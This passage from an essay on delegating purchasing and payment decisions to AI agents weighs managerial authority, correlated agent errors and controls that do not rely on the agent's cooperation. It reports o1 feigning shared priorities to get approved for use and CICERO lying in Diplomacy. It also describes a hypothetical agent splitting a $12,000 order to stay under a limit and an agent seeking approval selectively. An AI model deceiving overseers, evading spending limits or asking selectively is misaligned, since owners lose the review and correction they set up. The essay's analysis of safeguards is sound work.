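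Kennedy's objection applies here too, since "the lowest cost" can seem to justify the thin towels. A practical test is whether the agent can point to an instruction or earlier decision that a manager could check. If it can only argue that the change would be good for the company, it should propose the change and wait. The argument from controls favours the manager, who has to answer to the owners for their guests' comfort, even though the agent may well know more about towels than she does.

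For Komesar, the people who matter most may be outside the company. Suppose the agent works out that paying 200 small suppliers 60 days later would save the company $20,000 a year and cost each supplier $150. The change would do more harm than good, because the suppliers would lose $30,000 in total, but none of them is likely to risk losing a customer by objecting over $150.

Asking the manager doesn't solve this problem, because her company gains from the delay. Under the off-switch model, her approval would even count as a success. The suppliers need an institution where their losses count to protect them, such as a legislature that sets a payment deadline. The agent should keep to that deadline whatever the manager wants. Where there is no such law, the manager should decide and give the suppliers notice, so that they can raise their prices or leave. The agent's developer could forbid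 late payment for all its customers, but it would then be setting commercial policy for thousands of companies, and it hasn't heard from the suppliers either.

Vermeule asks about error rates and about what happens when many decision-makers follow the same method. Suppose 1,000 companies each make one similar purchase a day. If human buyers independently get 2% of them wrong, there are about 20 bad purchases a day. Now suppose all the companies use copies of one agent that errs half as often, but every copy makes the same mistake at once. The average falls to ten bad purchases a day, with all 1,000 going wrong on about one day in 100 and none on the other days.

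For detergent, the agent is still the better choice, but it may not be if the mistake is believing a false safety warning about a supplier. With human buyers, the supplier loses about 20 customers and can telephone them to explain. With the agents, it loses all 1,000 in a day and may not survive. Each company could be right to prefer the agent, and all of them together could still be worse off. Vermeule used the term "fallacy of composition" for the mistake of assuming that what is true of each member must be true of the group.

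A second copy of the agent would be a poor check on the first because it would probably treat the same warning as true, but a different model might not. He and colleagues treated disagreement between models as a defect to reduce, but a company could also use it to decide when to involve a person. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models with similar training data may make some of the same ones.

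### Skill without control

A falling error rate on ordinary work is not enough reason to give an agent more freedom, because it doesn't show what the agent will do when a restriction stands between it and its goal. Boeglin describes a 2024 test in which researchers told OpenAI's o1 model to maximise economic growth "at all cost". The model then had to submit a plan to a fictional city planner who cared most about sustainability. It decided to pretend to share her priorities so that she would approve it for use. The instruction practically invited such behaviour, so the test shows that the model could deceive, but not how often it would.

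Meta's CICERO, a program that played the strategy game Diplomacy, is harder to dismiss. Meta had trained it to be honest, but it still broke promises and lied on its way to winning. In 2026, AI developers reported several incidents outside games in which agents went beyond what the developers had authorised.

Greater skill makes this problem worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways around a restriction. An agent that chooses suppliers well might also discover that it can buy a $12,000 boiler by splitting the order into three to stay under the limit. Even if the purchase is a good one, the agent has made a decision that belonged to someone else, because the owners set the limit so that a person would review large orders.

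The company therefore needs controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Its bank can refuse payments above a limit and flag several payments to one supplier on the same day. The agent's account can block orders to new suppliers until a manager adds them. The company can also log every order in a record the agent can't alter, so that an auditor can look for split purchases afterwards. With these controls, the company can gradually raise the limits for the kinds of order the agent has handled well, and lower them if it finds a problem.

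Counting how often the agent asks for help is a weaker safeguard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to seek human input might show that it shares its principal's aims, since such an agent loses less by being corrected. But they point out that a strategic agent could ask often when it expects approval and act alone when it doesn't. An auditor should therefore look at the orders the agent didn't ask about, starting with those a manager would probably have refused.
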